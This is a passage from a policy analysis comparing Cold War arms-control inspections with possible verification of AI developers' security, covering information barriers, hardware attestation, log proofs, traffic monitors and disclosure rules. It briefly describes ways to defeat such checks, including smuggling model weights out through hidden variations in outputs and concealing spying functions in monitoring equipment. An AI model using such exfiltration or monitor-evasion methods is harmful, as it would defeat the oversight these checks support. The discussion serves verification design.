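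CargoScan, a device at one factory, could not detect missiles built secretly at another. The Americans knew that the Soviet Union could hide some violations, and they accepted that risk. The two intelligence services remained unequal, but the difference mattered less because each side learned so little beyond what it needed.

Soviet negotiators had said for years that inspectors would look for the weaknesses of Soviet weapons, but in the mid-1980s several Soviet agencies re-examined this fear and decided that it was exaggerated. At a Politburo meeting on conventional forces in August 1986, an adviser argued that the Soviet Union would also learn useful things about American forces. Marshal Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, objected that foreigners would "see all that shame", meaning the disorganised state of Soviet divisions in Europe, but the politicians overruled him. Foreign Minister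 Shevardnadze later wrote that much of the resistance to inspections had been an effort to hide weaknesses and inadequacies. Gorbachev may have welcomed inspections because they would help him supervise his own military.

By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Inspections ended on schedule in 2001. Unequal intelligence gains had little to do with the treaty's collapse in 2019, when the United States withdrew over a Russian missile that it said broke the limits.

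### Equal flights under Open Skies

The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992 and in force from 2002, tried to make intelligence collection equal. Its members, eventually 34 states across North America, Europe and the former Soviet Union, let one another fly unarmed aircraft with cameras over their whole territory. Eisenhower had proposed something similar in 1955, but the Soviet Union rejected it as spying. Washington would have gained more from that exchange because, as the CIA had explained in 1951, Moscow could already learn a great deal about an open country from maps and newspapers, while Washington knew little about Soviet bases.

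Under the Open Skies Treaty, each member had to accept a yearly quota of observation flights and could not make more flights over others than it accepted. The United States had to accept up to 42, as did Russia and Belarus, which shared a quota. Portugal, a much smaller country, had to accept two.

The treaty also limited the detail that sensors could record. Ordinary photographs could have a ground resolution of no better than 30 centimetres, which is roughly enough to tell a tank from a truck. The limits were 50 centimetres for infrared images and three metres for radar. Cameras record more detail at lower altitudes, so members tested each one over targets on the ground and set a minimum altitude for its use. Every sensor had to be a type that all members could buy.

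These rules gave the host a good deal of control. It had at least 72 hours' notice before the visitors arrived and saw their planned route a day before the flight. Its officials could examine the aircraft and ride along, or it could require the visitors to use one of the host's planes. But it could restrict a route only for flight safety, so it could not declare a military base off limits.

The host also received a copy of everything the visitors photographed, and any other member could buy one. The host therefore knew exactly what its rival had collected, whereas it would be hard to know everything a human inspector remembered. Sharing helped members without spy satellites most, since they got pictures of Russian forces that they could show their own publics without Washington's permission.

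Equal flights with equal cameras still produced unequal gains because the United States had better satellites. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American satellites alone would have spotted 95% of changes at Russian bases, and Russian satellites 60% of changes at American ones. If the flights raised those figures to 96% and 75%, the United States would gain one percentage point and Russia fifteen.

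American officials made essentially this complaint about the Open Skies flights. Vincent Stewart, then head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told a House committee in 2016 that the flights, combined with Russia's ability to process the images, gave Moscow a significant advantage and basic intelligence on American infrastructure, bases and ports. When the Trump administration announced the American withdrawal from the treaty in May 2020, it said that Russia appeared to be using the imagery to plan strikes on critical infrastructure. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* reports that many experts were sceptical.

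The complaint that Russia gained more per flight was probably right, but the gain was probably small. By 2020 anyone could buy satellite images that were nearly or just as detailed as the treaty's. The United States also used the treaty much more, making 196 flights over Russia between 2002 and 2016, while Russia made 71 over the United States. Aircraft do have some advantages over satellites, since they can fly below clouds and choose their route and time. Stewart's point about processing is also fair, because Russia had begun to replace film with digital cameras, and the treaty limited the detail in each picture but not how analysts could process thousands of them.

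The American complaint also left out what allies gained. The United States might learn nothing new from a photograph of a Russian airfield taken under the treaty, while Poland or Norway might learn a lot. If the United States wanted its allies to be well informed, it should have counted some of their gain as its own.

Unequal intelligence gain was one reason the United States withdrew from the Open Skies Treaty. It also accused Russia of breaking the treaty by restricting flights over Kaliningrad and along part of the Georgian border. After the United States left in November 2020, Russia worried that the remaining members would give it images of Russian territory taken on treaty flights, while Russia could no longer fly over the United States. Russia asked for guarantees, did not get the ones it wanted, and left in December 2021.

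The equal rules had nevertheless kept the flights between Russia and the United States going for eighteen years, through the wars in Georgia and eastern Ukraine.

### Trading missile test data

A missile on a test flight broadcasts measurements, called telemetry, that engineers use to check how its engines, fuel and guidance are performing. Anyone with an antenna in the right place can record them. Both superpowers recorded each other's telemetry during the Cold War, and the Soviet Union later began to encrypt much of its own.

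START, signed in 1991, required the United States and the Soviet Union to stop hiding the data their missiles broadcast during test flights and to hand over recordings, along with the information needed to interpret them. The data helped each side check the other's compliance with the treaty's limits on throw-weight, the weight that a missile could deliver, and on the number of warheads that each type of missile could carry.

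Handing over the recordings also made up for a difference in how well each side could intercept signals from the other's tests. The United States had ships, aircraft and ground stations for listening to Soviet tests, and had probably recorded more than the Soviet Union could. Under START, each side got a full recording from the other, however good its own antennas were. Because the treaty also restricted encryption, each side could compare that recording with whatever it had intercepted itself.

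By the time the two governments negotiated New START, signed in 2010, Moscow thought the exchange had become one-sided. Russia was testing new missiles, while the United States was mostly testing designs from the 1970s and 1980s that Russia had been studying for years. If both handed over all their test data, Washington would learn about the next generation of Russian missiles and Moscow would learn little. In December 2009 Vladimir Putin, then prime minister, suggested that the Americans supply information about their missile defences if they wanted information about Russia's offensive weapons, but they did not agree.

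| | START (1991) | New START (2010) |
|---|---|---|
| Tests covered | Nearly all tests of long-range missiles | Up to five launches a year, the same number from each side |
| Who chose the tests | No choice, apart from limited exceptions | The state that launched the missile |
| Encryption | Banned, with limited exceptions | No general ban |
| Use of the data | Checking throw-weight and warhead numbers | Openness, since the treaty's limits could be checked without it |

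New START required the two sides to exchange missile test data "on a parity basis", with a joint commission agreeing the number of launches each year. Each side could choose which of its tests to share, and this probably helped Russia more than the equal numbers did. As an invented example, suppose Russia tested new missiles eight times and old ones four times in a year, while the United States tested only old ones. Under START's rules, the Americans would have received data on about eight tests of new missiles. Under New START, if the agreed number were five, Russia could share data on its four tests of old missiles and only one test of a new one. A state could therefore protect its most sensitive work without breaking the rule of equal numbers.

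The exchange continued for about a decade. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023 over the war in Ukraine, and the United States stopped providing test data that June. The treaty expired in February 2026.

The New START compromise was possible largely because neither side needed the missile-test data to catch cheating. The treaty did not limit throw-weight, and inspectors counted the warheads on deployed missiles directly. Both governments could therefore make the exchange small enough to be harmless. If the United States had needed the data, it could hardly have let Russia decide which tests to reveal.

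### What carries over to AI developers

Cold War negotiators could often avoid inspections by limiting something visible. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on the number of missiles, checked by inspectors. American officials privately concluded that they did not want such inspections either, partly because inspections could reveal American warhead designs. According to Coe and Vaynman, SALT I, signed in 1972, avoided the need for inspections by limiting missile silos and submarines, which satellites could see better than the missiles themselves.

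If governments wanted to limit computing, they might check data centres from outside in a similar way, since these are also large and visible. This method would not work for security, because outside observers cannot see how well a developer is protected.

The CIA's rule that inspectors should count things and avoid technical detail would be difficult to apply to AI developers, because security inspectors mostly have to judge technical detail. CargoScan worked because the banned missile and the permitted one differed in a single measurable dimension. Security has no such measure, since one neglected gap can undo good protection everywhere else. But starting with the least sensitive sites and having both sides take each step at the same time would be as practical for AI developers as for armies.

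Quotas would also work poorly for inspections of AI developers. Allowing Russia only a few flights limited how much territory it could photograph in a year, but a single visit to an AI developer might reveal the names of everyone with access to the weights. Letting the inspected state choose what to reveal, as New START did, would be worse. A government allowed to choose five laboratories to show would pick its most secure, and its rival would learn almost nothing about the rest.

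Sharing results would also have a different effect in AI inspections. A host lost little when Portugal bought a picture of an airfield that satellites had already photographed. If 34 governments received a report on an AI laboratory's weaknesses, the report would be only as secure as the weakest of their computer networks. The host would still benefit from its own copy, because it would know what its rival had learned and could start repairs.

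The Soviet change of mind in 1986 is only partly encouraging. Some AI companies probably object to inspections because they are embarrassed about their security, much as Soviet generals were embarrassed about their divisions, and a government might reasonably overrule them. However, the Politburo was willing to let foreigners see the disorder because it judged that this would hardly affect the military balance. At an AI developer, a thief could exploit disorder in the access rules or the software updates.

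Biological weapons may be a closer precedent than missiles. Daley notes that a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and that the building around it may hold valuable commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. Inspectors therefore have to look closely at legitimate work, as they would at an AI laboratory. In 1991 the United States opposed stronger monitoring of the ban on biological weapons, even though it knew by then that the Soviet Union had run an enormous secret programme. According to a history that Coe and Vaynman cite, its main aim was to protect its own biodefence research. Disputes over commercial secrets and export controls were further obstacles, and the ban still has no standing inspectorate.

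## Can inspectors confirm that security is good without learning how to defeat it?

Inspectors can confirm some facts about a developer's security without learning how to defeat it, but these facts are far from enough to show that the security is good. A device could show them that outgoing data stays below a limit, or that no more than twenty people can copy the weights, and reveal almost nothing else. Inspectors still wouldn't know whether those twenty people are loyal, or whether the software contains a flaw that its makers haven't found, because no device can show either.

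For any method, it matters how much it reveals and whether it reduces the advantage a strong intelligence service has over a weak one. A method that halves what each side learns may leave that advantage just as large if only one side can use the rest. Nearly all the candidate methods come from work on checking warheads or computing, so conclusions about how they would work for security are mostly inference.

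### Knowing what the other side collected

A host can decide where a human inspector walks and for how long, but it can't stop the inspector from looking around. Even if it confiscates the inspector's notebook, it won't know what the inspector remembers. With a fixed camera, both sides can set the line of sight and the level of detail. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* uses this comparison to explain demonstrable control, the inspected state's ability to confirm what a monitoring method collects and what it does not. Older tools give the host more control because both sides already understand them and the inspecting state reveals little by explaining how they work. AI offers the least demonstrable control of the four technologies Vaynman assesses, because states keep their algorithms secret and nobody can be sure what an algorithm will infer.

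Daley extends the idea from single tools to a whole inspection regime and calls the requirement filterability. It must be possible to separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and the inspected state must be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Daley wants the technical body that runs the regime to specify in advance what each method could reveal, test how much leaks when inspectors ask repeatedly or combine the answers with other data, and limit how long anyone keeps the records.

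At least one draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, would instead have the coalition's technical body pass all inspection results to the United States and China unfiltered, so that each can reach its own verdict. This protects both governments against bias in the technical body, but it also gives the stronger intelligence service all the results to analyse.

There is some evidence that filtering works on a small scale. Daley cites recent research on minimal disclosure that demonstrated a way to measure and reduce leakage in six bounded verification tasks, but he does not think it shows that a whole regime could withstand a state adversary. Security inspection is probably harder than a bounded task because the host may not know which facts are dangerous. And if a control has failed, filtering cannot hide the weakness without also hiding the inspection's result.

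Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more hopeful that new tools could make AI governance credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets. A post on the forum LessWrong, *When verification brings no significant risks, refusal is a confession*, argues that a government or company has no legitimate reason to refuse a check that demonstrably reveals nothing it is entitled to hide. That may be right, but no existing form of security inspection clearly meets that condition, so a government could still have legitimate reasons to refuse one.

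### Devices that show only the answer

An information barrier measures something secret but shows the inspector only what both sides agreed to reveal. In warhead verification, a detector reads the radiation from a closed container, and a computer in the same sealed box compares the reading with agreed values. The inspector sees a green or red light. The full reading could reveal how the weapon works, so it never leaves the box. Researchers have also worked on zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything more. For warheads, such a proof could confirm that two objects are the same without disclosing their physical characteristics.

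At an AI developer, a similar box could read the permission records for the weights, count the people who can copy them, and show either "twenty or fewer" or "more than twenty". The inspectors would never see the names, which would do a lot to protect against recruitment, a method that could benefit even a weak intelligence service. The box could also check whether critical software fixes were installed within seven days, without showing which products the developer uses.

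The difficulty is ensuring that the box reads accurate data. A host cannot easily alter the radiation from a warhead, but an access list is a file that the host wrote. The developer could give the box an old copy, or five people could share one account. The box would have no way to prevent account sharing. To rule out an old copy, it would have to read from the machine that grants access, which means putting a device that a rival helped design inside one of the developer's most sensitive systems.

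In 2021, Vaynman described barriers for warheads as still in research and development. The counting software for an access list would be simple to write, but there is no public sign that two rival states have tried such a barrier.

### Ten controls and one answer

Suppose a treaty lists ten controls, including the access limit, the seven-day rule and the separation of networks, and a device reports a pass or a fail for each. *ZK-SR117* (2026), a design for checking banks' lending models, calculates how much information such a scheme would leak. Each answer carries at most one bit, so ten controls checked every quarter leak at most 40 bits a year. This limit holds even for an adversary who sees every answer. The paper cautions that such an adversary might extract more because answers about the same unchanged system are linked, but these links can only lower the total.

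Designers cannot reduce the information leaked much below one bit per answer without making the check less reliable. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026) derives a minimum for a different problem, proving that a person wrote a text. If honest and dishonest cases are equally common, a check that accepts all honest cases and 5.8% of dishonest ones must leak at least about 0.81 bits per decision.

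The size of a disclosure doesn't measure how useful it is to an attacker, even when it is only forty bits. Reporting that control 7 fails takes a single bit, and an attacker might value that bit more than a year of door records.

Suppose exactly one of the ten controls is weak, and a strong service needs a month to test each one and break in if it can. Without findings, the service would need 5.5 months on average. If the device reports which control failed, it needs one month. A combined answer for all ten would hide which control failed, but if the inspectors can choose which controls to combine, each answer lets them rule out about half of the remaining controls.

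| Pass-or-fail answers about chosen groups | Controls still under suspicion | Average time to get in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5.5 months |
| One | 5 | 3 months |
| Two | 2 or 3 | 1.8 months |
| Three | 1 or 2 | 1.2 months |
| Four | 1 | 1 month |

Repeated answers about the same ten controls can have a similar effect. If a developer fails in March, replaces its login system in April and passes in May, the old login system was probably the problem. The rival can then look for other developers that still use it.

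A safer design would tell only the developer which control failed, allow 60 days for repairs, and then give the rival one combined answer. The delay would also remove an advantage that a faster service would otherwise have. Suppose the developer repairs a fault on day 60. A strong service that needs one month per control could try two controls before then, which would give it a 20% chance of getting in. If the device named the fault on the first day, that chance would rise to 100%. A weak service that needs four months per control would have no chance either way. The exploitation gain from immediate disclosure would therefore be 80 percentage points for the strong service and zero for the weak one, and waiting would remove that difference.

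The combined answer still reveals something if the developer fails. Suppose the developer can repair seven of the ten controls within 60 days, while the other three, such as shielding around a server hall, take longer. If each control is equally likely to be the weak one, there is a 70% chance that the developer fixes the weakness and passes. There is a 30% chance that it fails, and the rival can then infer that one of the three slow controls is weak. The strong service would then need two months on average to get in, instead of 5.5. A longer repair period would make failure less likely, but the inspecting state would have to wait longer to learn whether the developer complied.

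### Machines that report their own configuration

With hardware attestation, a machine produces signed evidence of the software it is running. When a server starts, a protected part of the chip computes a fingerprint of each piece of software. The fingerprint is a short string that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs the list of fingerprints with a secret key from the manufacturer, and an inspector compares the fingerprints with an agreed list.

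A developer could also encrypt its weights so that only machines with the right fingerprints receive the key. This would support the claim that the weights run only on listed machines with agreed software. When a machine leaves the list, the developer could prove that it had wiped the machine's memory, for example by filling the memory with random data and reading it back at an inspector's request. None of this would rule out an unencrypted copy that someone made earlier or keeps in another building.

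Attestation also provides little evidence of whether the agreed software is good. *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that attestation is evidence that specified code ran, not that the code enforced the right rules about disclosure. A badly designed access system would still produce a valid fingerprint.

Plain attestation probably widens the gap between the two services. Both sides need to know what a configuration contains before they can agree on it. The rival can then build a copy in its own laboratory and search it for flaws for as long as it likes, which strong services do best. A pass can also help a service that already holds an unpublished flaw in the agreed software, because it learns that its attack should work, while a service without one learns almost nothing. The parties could reduce this problem by building the configuration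 from open-source parts that many outsiders have examined, or by using an information barrier that checks the system against the agreed configuration without revealing what the configuration contains.

The chips are another weak point. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) found that the security features of current AI chips were unlikely to be robust. Leading chips such as Nvidia's lacked a separate region reserved for security functions. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that held a high certification. Intel counted 55 flaws found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technology for protected computing. Manufacturers usually can't repair such flaws in chips they have already sold, and replacing 4 million Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

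Each side would also have to trust the company that put the secret key in the chip. If a Chinese developer used Nvidia chips, Beijing might distrust the American designer. If it used Huawei chips, Washington could not be sure that Huawei had kept the key from the Chinese government, which could use it to forge the reports.

Protected computing exists in commercial products but is not ready for this use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes Nvidia's version on the H100 as the most relevant, because the protected area is on the AI chip itself, but concludes that attestation good enough for governance still requires research and development. Protected computing can also add substantial overhead, particularly in training, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026).

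### Proofs about logs and traffic

A developer could log every login, copy and software fix, and send its rival a fingerprint of the log each day. The rival could not read the log from the fingerprint, but if the developer later changed the log, it would no longer match. In a dispute, the developer could reveal one entry and keep the rest secret. Scher and Thiergart compare a similar scheme to a private blockchain whose owner reveals only selected blocks.

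A fingerprint does not hide an entry that a rival can guess. The rival could compute the fingerprint of every version of every likely product and look for a match, and a strong intelligence service would have a longer list of products to try. The developer can prevent this by mixing a secret random number into each entry before taking the fingerprint. False entries are harder to prevent, because a fingerprint can show that the log has not changed since the developer sent it, but not that the log was complete or true.

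Traffic is easier to check because a device on the cable can record it independently. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes capturing, fingerprinting and timestamping everything that enters or leaves a data centre, so that the host can later show that its declared work accounts for all of it. The proposal does not cover undeclared sites. To check security, inspectors would mostly need to know how much data leaves. If a model's weights take up two terabytes and outgoing data is capped at 20 gigabytes a day, a thief would need at least 100 days to send them out. The cap would not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

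A thief could slowly smuggle a model's weights out through its ordinary outputs. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes an attack that hides secret messages in small variations in the outputs, which look like the harmless numerical noise of parallel computing. But the paper found that modern systems give exactly the same result when someone repeats the calculation with the same key settings, so an inspector who can rerun a sample could detect altered outputs. The rerun requires the weights and the users' inputs, so it would have to take place somewhere the host controls.

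Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle let the developer prove that every critical fix in the log was installed within seven days without revealing a single entry. Researchers disagree about how far this technique can go. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, are optimistic about using it to verify training runs. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, point out that producing proofs about large AI models with existing systems takes a prohibitive amount of computation. A log of software fixes is tiny by comparison, so computation is probably a much weaker objection there.

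To save money, Anchuri and colleagues have the prover commit to a record of the whole calculation and reveal only a few entries along random paths. Their method can miss a change confined to a few places. If the widest layer of the model has 10,000 units, a single path may have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of catching such a change. Random checks of a security log would have the same weakness. If a log has a million entries and one of them records a theft, an inspector who opens 1,000 at random has a 0.1% chance of seeing it. Sampling works well for checking a total, such as chip-hours used, but a developer's security can depend on a single entry.

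Some questions may be impossible to answer this way. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) cites limits on how quickly anyone can verify a calculation that consults an outside source of answers, even when secrecy is not required. Whether staff responded sensibly to an alert could be such a question, because the answer depends on a person's judgement.

### Equipment that both sides build

Cable monitors and sealed boxes could themselves be used to attack a developer. A device that can read the access records might be able to copy them, and one on the outgoing cable receives everything that leaves. Baker and colleagues warn that, without strong precautions, a state could hide spying or sabotage functions in monitoring equipment. A cable monitor can also check the contents of traffic only if the traffic is unencrypted or the monitor has the key. A developer that gave up encryption for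 inspectors would make its data easier to steal.

Baker and colleagues suggest that both states use the same devices, with simple designs that experts from each side have examined and perhaps developed together. The host would scan every device, take apart a random sample, and supervise manufacture and assembly. It would also limit what the devices can transmit, ideally by keeping them off the internet so that the rival cannot send a command to many of them at once.

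These precautions work better against widespread tampering than against a single bad device. Suppose the host takes apart 50 of 1,000 devices. If 100 of the 1,000 contain a hidden function, the host is almost certain to find one. If only one does, the host has a 5% chance of finding it, and that device may be enough for a theft.

Equal rights to examine the equipment would also favour the stronger service, which would be better at hiding a change in a chip and at finding changes the other side had hidden. Simple designs reduce this advantage because they have fewer places to hide anything, but inspectors can confirm less with them. A power meter, for example, reveals little about how a developer works, but *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) concludes that no verifier today could achieve its tightest limits on hidden computing.

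A better approach for the weaker side may be to assume the equipment cannot be trusted and control what information leaves the site. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a system that could be added quickly to existing data centres. It does not need chips that both sides trust, because it controls how information moves between its parts, repeats calculations and cross-checks the results. Baker and colleagues describe a related arrangement, in which the inspecting state supplies and operates the computers in an inner room while the host controls the room around it. The host can block radio signals, search people as they leave, and restrict outgoing data.

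This arrangement probably narrows the gap more than any amount of joint examination. If a rival's chip can send out only one approved answer, the host doesn't have to find every trick in it. Many more states can guard a room and a cable than can examine billions of transistors. The host still has to watch for signals hidden in the timing of the answer, and for sabotage, which can happen without the chip sending anything out.

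The equipment has reached the pilot stage. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot by its publisher, Amodo, with cable monitors on one rack of Nvidia H200s. It also describes a test site run by Lucid Computing, with racks of H100 servers and a government-funded team of attackers who control the test plan and publish failures as well as successes. Amodo builds such equipment, so it has an interest in sounding confident. A rack on friendly premises is also a much easier case than a data centre in a rival country, and Baker and colleagues judged in 2025 that many of the technologies still had to be built or stress-tested. They estimated that the strictest compute checks might need millions of devices. Security checks on outgoing traffic would need far fewer, because they are made where traffic leaves the building rather than at every chip.

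### Tests that the host runs

The host could also attack its own systems while the other side watches. Suppose the two states agree on a list of 30 tests, and the inspectors choose five on the day. In one test, the developer's staff try to send a large dummy file out of the protected network. The inspectors see how much got out and whether the alarm went off, but not the route the staff tried or any software that blocked them.

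A witnessed test can support claims about what a system does, such as that the cap on outgoing data holds or that guards respond to an opened door within five minutes. It needs no foreign equipment inside the network, so it gives a strong intelligence service less to tamper with than a sealed box would. But inspectors also learn less from it, because the host has a strong incentive to attack itself gently. If they ask to see the method to check that the attempt was serious, they learn how the defences work.

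The inspectors also can't conclude from a failed attack that a better one would fail. *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* makes this point about privacy audits, which can disprove a guarantee with a successful attack but can't certify one, because a stronger attack may always exist. The strongest service knows the most about those stronger attacks, so it could watch a rival pass all five tests and know of a sixth that the rival would fail.

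Daley's proposals for testing verification systems would help with this problem. He wants the parties to agree beforehand on the kind of attacker they are guarding against, have others repeat the tests, and publish the uncertainty in the results. For sensitive tests, a panel that both sides trust would protect the methods and release only the conclusions. Companies already hire outsiders to attack their systems as a test, so the method is well established domestically. It is untried between rivals in AI, though in 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare their instruments.

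Neither witnessed tests nor any of the devices can prove that staff are loyal. A sealed box could confirm that everyone with access to the weights was screened in the past six months, but the screening may have missed something, and a person's circumstances can change the day after.

### What happens after an alarm

All these methods reveal least when nothing goes wrong. If a device reports a failure that the developer disputes, the inspecting state will want to see more, and the host may have to disclose more than the initial result. For example, Scher and Thiergart describe a filter for AI systems that would return only "permitted" or "not permitted", but content marked "not permitted" could go to a multinational committee for closer inspection.

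A false alarm could force the host to reveal the information the device was meant to protect. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a LessWrong version of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposal, warns that an agreement will collapse if the inspecting state treats every technical fault as a deliberate violation. But if a host can always blame a malfunction, the checks won't deter it from cheating. The proposal therefore calls for agreed steps of increasing disclosure that end in a finding of either error or malice. In a security inspection, the last step might be disclosing the full access list or the complete log.

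A strong service could try to exploit this procedure. If it can interfere with a sensor from outside, it can set off an alarm and then demand the disclosure that follows. It can also learn more from the routine answers by combining them with what it already knows. Daley describes a cycle that could result: a host that fears such inferences provides less data, which leaves more doubt about compliance, and the other side then asks for more access. Better analysis might settle some of the doubt, but it also increases what the stronger service can infer.

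The parties could agree in advance on a limit to disclosure, so that no alarm, real or false, leads to the release of the names or the network diagram. The inspecting state would then have to accept that some disputes will end without an answer.

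## What rules could make up for unequal capacity?

Rules could make up for part of the difference between two intelligence services, and most of the useful ones apply while the inspectors are still on site. After the inspectors leave, the host depends on their promise not to exploit what they found. The closest test of such a promise is a 2015 agreement between the United States and China on commercial hacking, which seems to have roughly held for about two years. Terms that openly favour the weaker service are harder to agree on, because Washington and Beijing would have to agree on which service is weaker, which neither can prove.

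### Promising not to use what inspectors learn

The simplest rule is a promise to use inspectors' findings only to judge compliance. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state breaks such a promise by starting a conflict, which everyone can see. A state could also break it by using the findings to steal model weights, which is much harder to police.

The host may never notice the theft. If it does, investigators may need months or years to work out who was responsible, and the accused government will deny it. The host would also have to show that the thief used something learned on an inspection, which could be hard, especially if the thief is very capable. In the invented example used earlier for exploitation gain, the middling service had a 20% chance of success without the findings and 50% with them, so if it succeeds, there is a 60% chance that the findings made the difference. For the very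 strong service, which went from 80% to 90%, that chance is only 11%.

A host might even keep quiet about a theft it could prove. If it learned of the theft by reading the thief's internal messages, publishing the evidence would show the thief which of its networks the host had entered. Coe and Vaynman connect their trade-off to this "disclosure dilemma", in which a state that exposes cheating may lose its ability to detect future cheating.

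The promise would still have some use. States usually treat stealing secrets as ordinary espionage, but under a treaty it would be a breach that could end the inspections or trigger sanctions.

### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal intellectual property for commercial advantage. They also promised that each government would respond to the other's requests for help with malicious activity online. Senior officials would meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well each side responded, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*. The agreement did not provide for inspectors or penalties.

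The United States had prepared penalties separately. In May 2014, prosecutors charged five Chinese military hackers with spying on six American organisations in nuclear power, metals and solar energy. In April 2015, Obama signed an order that let the Treasury freeze the property of anyone responsible for large-scale theft of trade secrets by hacking. The Treasury had not used the order against anyone by mid-October, according to *U.S.–China Cyber Agreement* (Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues, 2015). But American officials had hinted before the summit that they might use it against Chinese targets.

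Break-ins fell from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016, according to Segal's *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*. The main figures come from *Red Line Drawn*, which the American security company FireEye published in June 2016. FireEye studied 262 successful break-ins since early 2013 by 72 groups that it believed were based in China, and 182 of the break-ins hit American companies, according to Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*.

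Most of this drop came too early for the agreement to explain it. *Red Line Drawn* dates the start of the drop to the middle of 2014. The Cipher Brief's *Why Beijing Is Curbing Industrial Spying on the West*, which also draws on FireEye's work, puts the number of operations at just over 30 by early 2015 and about two dozen around the time of the agreement. On those figures, roughly two thirds of the drop happened before Xi made his promise. The threat of sanctions and the negotiations may have caused some of it.

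Segal lists several other explanations. Xi's anti-corruption campaign may have stopped officials from using state resources for private hacking, and his reform of the army put cyber operations under tighter central control. Chinese hackers may also have changed targets. The Russian security company Kaspersky reported that their attacks on Russian defence, nuclear and aviation firms nearly tripled in early 2016. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* adds the view that commercial theft may never have been a priority for China's central government.

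The explanation that matters most for inspections is that the hackers got better. Dave Aitel, a former NSA official whom Segal quotes, argued that a service able to break into any target doesn't need to attack them all. In Fortune's *China’s Cyber Spying on the U.S. Has Drastically Changed* (2016), FireEye's Laura Galante said that intruders were still getting in and packaging data, which they typically do just before stealing it. Her company had seen no theft in 2015 or 2016, but it could have missed some. A service that needs only one good break-in at an AI developer could carry it out without noticeably changing a downward trend in recorded attacks.

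By November 2018, American officials were saying that China had broken the agreement. Rob Joyce of the NSA told a conference that China was "well beyond the bounds" of it, although Reuters reported that he also described a dramatic drop in attacks since 2015. According to Bloomberg's *China Violating Cyber Agreement With U.S., NSA Official Says*, he said China's behaviour had begun to worsen the previous year. In December 2018, the Justice Department charged two Chinese hackers, alleging that they had worked with the Ministry of State Security to steal from companies in at least a dozen countries. Beijing denied the accusations. As one reason for the apparent relapse, the Council on Foreign Relations suggests that Beijing may only ever have intended to stop getting caught.

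The 2015 US-China pledge on cyber theft gives some support for using a promise backed by a credible threat, though the evidence doesn't separate the effect of the promise from that of the threat. An inspection treaty would be harder to enforce. The 2015 pledge covered theft for commercial advantage but not spying for national security, and a government that copied an AI model could claim a security purpose, such as learning how well the model could hack. A useful pledge would therefore have to ban the theft whatever its purpose.

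Private companies also supplied the evidence of compliance in 2015. According to Lawfare, proof of good behaviour from companies like FireEye can encourage states to behave well. Such proof works when there are hundreds of break-ins to count, but only a handful of AI developers have models worth a major operation. If investigators normally detected two thefts a year, they would have about a 14% chance of detecting none in a given year even if the thieves had not changed their behaviour.

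### An inspector who finds a flaw and reports a pass

An arms inspector who finds a hidden missile has good reason to report it, but a security inspector who finds a flaw may prefer to report a pass and keep the flaw for his own intelligence service. The developer would then believe the site is secure and might stop looking for flaws, which would leave the host worse off than if there had been no inspection.

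When their agencies discover a software flaw, governments already have to decide whether to tell the maker. An inspecting service would face a similar choice, and its decision would depend on how well it could use what it found. Suppose a repair is worth 10 to the inspecting state, because a criminal group or a third country might otherwise steal the model, and a copy of the model is worth 100. A service with a 50% chance of exploiting the flaw expects to gain 50 by staying silent. A service with a 5% chance expects only 5, so it does better by reporting. In this example, the host can't trust the stronger service's reports.

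A treaty could require inspectors to give the host all their findings in writing before they leave. Under a comparable rule in the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors go through their preliminary findings with the host within 24 hours of finishing. Disclosure lets the host start repairs and learn what its rival knows. But nobody can search an inspector's memory, so the rule works only if the inspecting state chooses to follow it.

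The stronger intelligence service would probably object most to a rule that inspectors must report flaws to the developer. Its inspector might recognise a flaw that the service was already using against other targets, and reporting it would put those operations at risk. American companies might object too. If an American inspector told a Chinese developer about a flaw in a widely used product, the information might reach Chinese intelligence under China's reporting rules before the product's maker could fix it. The treaty could require inspectors to tell the maker at the same time, but users would still be exposed until the fix was ready.

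An inspector could also abuse the duty to report findings by burying one serious flaw among 500 trivial ones. Lohn says AI already finds more flaws than software maintainers can handle, and some maintainers have closed the programmes that rewarded people for reporting flaws. Inspectors should therefore have to rank their findings by severity.

### Time for repairs

The 60-day repair period suggested earlier for sealed devices could also apply to human inspectors, whose report would stay on site while the developer fixed the problems. Software researchers similarly tend to give a product's maker notice before they publish a flaw, typically 90 days, and Lohn suggests that the notice should now also depend on how many flaws the maker receives at once. An AI developer with 300 findings should probably also get more time than one with three.

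Holding back the report works much better with sealed devices than with human inspectors, who already know what it says. To make the delay effective, inspectors would have to stay in the host country without private contact with their government until the repairs were finished, and few experts would want to do that more than once.

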